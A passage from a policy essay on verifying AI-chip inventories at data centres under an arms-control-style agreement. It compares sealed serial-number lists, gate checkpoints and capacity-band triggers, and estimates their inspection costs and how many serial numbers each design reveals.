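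Suppose the operator replaces 40,000 H100s with 17,600 faster chips and total computing capacity stays the same. The other parties cannot learn of the change from the new deposit. But inspectors can choose 300 of the 100,000 original server slots and have the operator reveal the lines for those slots from before and after the upgrade. About 120 of the slots will have held H100s that are no longer there. Inspectors can ask where those 120 chips went, and the sample is large enough that they would probably notice if 1,000 of the 40,000 had never reached the buyer.

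Inspectors can therefore detect nearly as many diversions from declared sites with a sealed list as with a full register. A sealed list is less useful for finding undeclared chips, because nobody can compare the whole list with manufacturers' sales records. A second tree, arranged by serial number, would let a state prove whether a particular chip was on its list. Philippe and colleagues include a similar test, in which the United States would name the coordinates of a suspicious place and North Korea would prove whether it had declared a site there.

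Even a small sample can leak more than it seems to. If a manufacturer numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and k of them chosen at random have m as their highest number, then

chips produced ≈ m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

With 300 serial numbers, the typical error is about 0.3%. Allied analysts used this method to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. The chips at one site might not be a fair sample of a factory's output, but China would still have reason to worry about revealing Huawei's production. Manufacturers could prevent such estimates by giving each chip a random identifier for use in the register.

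The commitment proves only that the state has not changed its list. The list could have been false from the start, so inspectors still have to see the chips and test their identity. All parties also have to trust the hash function. After years of warnings, researchers found two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Perry proposes joining the hashes from an American and a Russian function, so that a forger would have to defeat both. Joining them does not protect secrecy in the same way, because a flaw in either function could reveal the list. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that preserve each of these protections as long as one of the functions provides it.

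### Reporting serial numbers at the gate

Inspectors could check chips as they enter and leave the site instead of sampling them inside the building. The state first declares how many chips of each model the site holds, and inspectors confirm the numbers with a full count. After that, the operator reports a chip's serial number only when the chip enters or leaves, along with its model and its origin or destination. Inspectors at a checkpoint compare some of the boxes with the reports. They then calculate how many chips of each model should be inside, as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear material, and the next full count shows whether any are missing.

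Baker suggests permanent checkpoints of this kind for chip factories. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar monitoring for missiles under a 1987 treaty. Scher and Thiergart would put cameras and perimeter controls around data centres to stop smuggling. A declaration that counts the chips inside a site by model and records serial numbers at the gate applies these methods to a site whose chips keep changing.

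A swap that uses a spare from the storeroom requires no report. The dead chip appears in the records only when it leaves for the manufacturer, perhaps on a monthly truck with 250 others in the low case, and the repair depot confirms which chips arrived. An upgrade creates much more work. If it took 25 days and replaced servers one for one, 200 old servers would leave and 200 new ones would arrive each day, carrying 3,200 chips in all. In return, the other parties would have the serial number of every H100 that left and could match it with the records at the buyer's gate. The records would also make it obvious if 40,000 H100s were replaced with fewer, faster chips.

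This design is weakest against chips that bypass the checkpoint. An H100 module is small enough to carry by hand. The next full count would reveal a loss, unless somebody had also smuggled in dead H100s to replace the missing chips. Inspectors could not detect the swap, because they have no serial numbers for the chips that were there at the start. A sealed list of those numbers, deposited on the first day, would solve this problem. Baker's measures against hidden chips would also help. Inspectors would compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms, and check items on their way out.

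The parties have to trust and pay for the guards and cameras. Staffing one checkpoint around the clock takes about five people, so 200 sites with one checkpoint each would need about 1,000. The records also contain the suppliers and delivery dates that states may most want to hide, although a state could seal those records as it would a list.

### An item check when capacity changes

The least intrusive design leaves serial numbers alone until a site's capacity moves outside an agreed band:

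1. The state declares the site's total capacity, which becomes the baseline, and deposits the fingerprint of a serial list.
2. Inspectors measure the capacity every quarter.
3. If the measurement or a newly declared total differs from the baseline by more than 1%, inspectors check 300 chips from the list and ask where any departed chips went.
4. Once they are satisfied, the new total becomes the baseline.

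Without the fingerprint, an operator could write a list that suited it after the alarm. The last step helps reveal gradual losses. If every quarterly declaration reset the baseline, a site could lose 0.9% of its chips each quarter, or about 3,500 H100s in a year, without triggering a check.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a similar sequence for exports, in which remote checks of the chips' locations run continuously and an anomaly leads to a video or on-site inspection. This is meant to limit costs, because in-person inspections take a lot of labour.

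Checking individual chips only after an alarm could save inspectors a lot of work. If a 1% band caused 36 false alarms in 800 visits, as in the earlier example, checking 300 chips after each alarm would mean 10,800 chip checks a year, compared with 240,000 if inspectors checked 300 on every visit. But a site that had lost 1,000 of its 100,000 H100s would be at the edge of the band, so a single measurement would trigger a check only about half the time.

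Replacing a chip in an ordinary repair would not trigger a check, though repeated swaps for faster chips would eventually push the total outside the band. An upgrade that raised capacity by 60% would trigger a check immediately. An upgrade that left the total unchanged would trigger one only if the agreement applied the band to removals and deliveries separately. In that case, removing 40% of the capacity would trigger a check even if new chips fully replaced it, but inspectors would have to trust the state to report the removal or watch the gate themselves.

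### How many serial numbers each design reveals

The table shows roughly how many of the example site's serial numbers the other parties or their inspectors would see in a year. It assumes the 3% replacement rate, quarterly inspections, a one-for-one upgrade to faster chips, and repairs in which every dead chip leaves the site and a new one arrives.

| Design | Year without an upgrade | Year with an upgrade |
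|---|---|---|
| Full register | 103,000 | 143,000 |
| List that stays on site | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sealed list | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Reports at the gate | 6,000 | 86,000 |
| Item check outside a 1% band | 50 | 350 |

The sealed list seems to offer the best trade-off for most commercial sites, since it gives inspectors most of what a full register would while showing them about 1% of the serial numbers. Reports at the gate suit repair depots and large resellers, where chips constantly pass through. The capacity band would work best alongside random checks, because it misses too much on its own.

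Military sites remain difficult under every design because inspectors need some way to reach the chips. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. Alternatively, the chips could be brought to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send a selected chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office, and lending them a replacement. A state could likewise send chips that inspectors picked from a sealed list to a neutral office outside the base. Inspectors would learn that the chips still existed and were probably in the country, but not whether they had come from the declared base or from a secret data centre a few hours' drive away.
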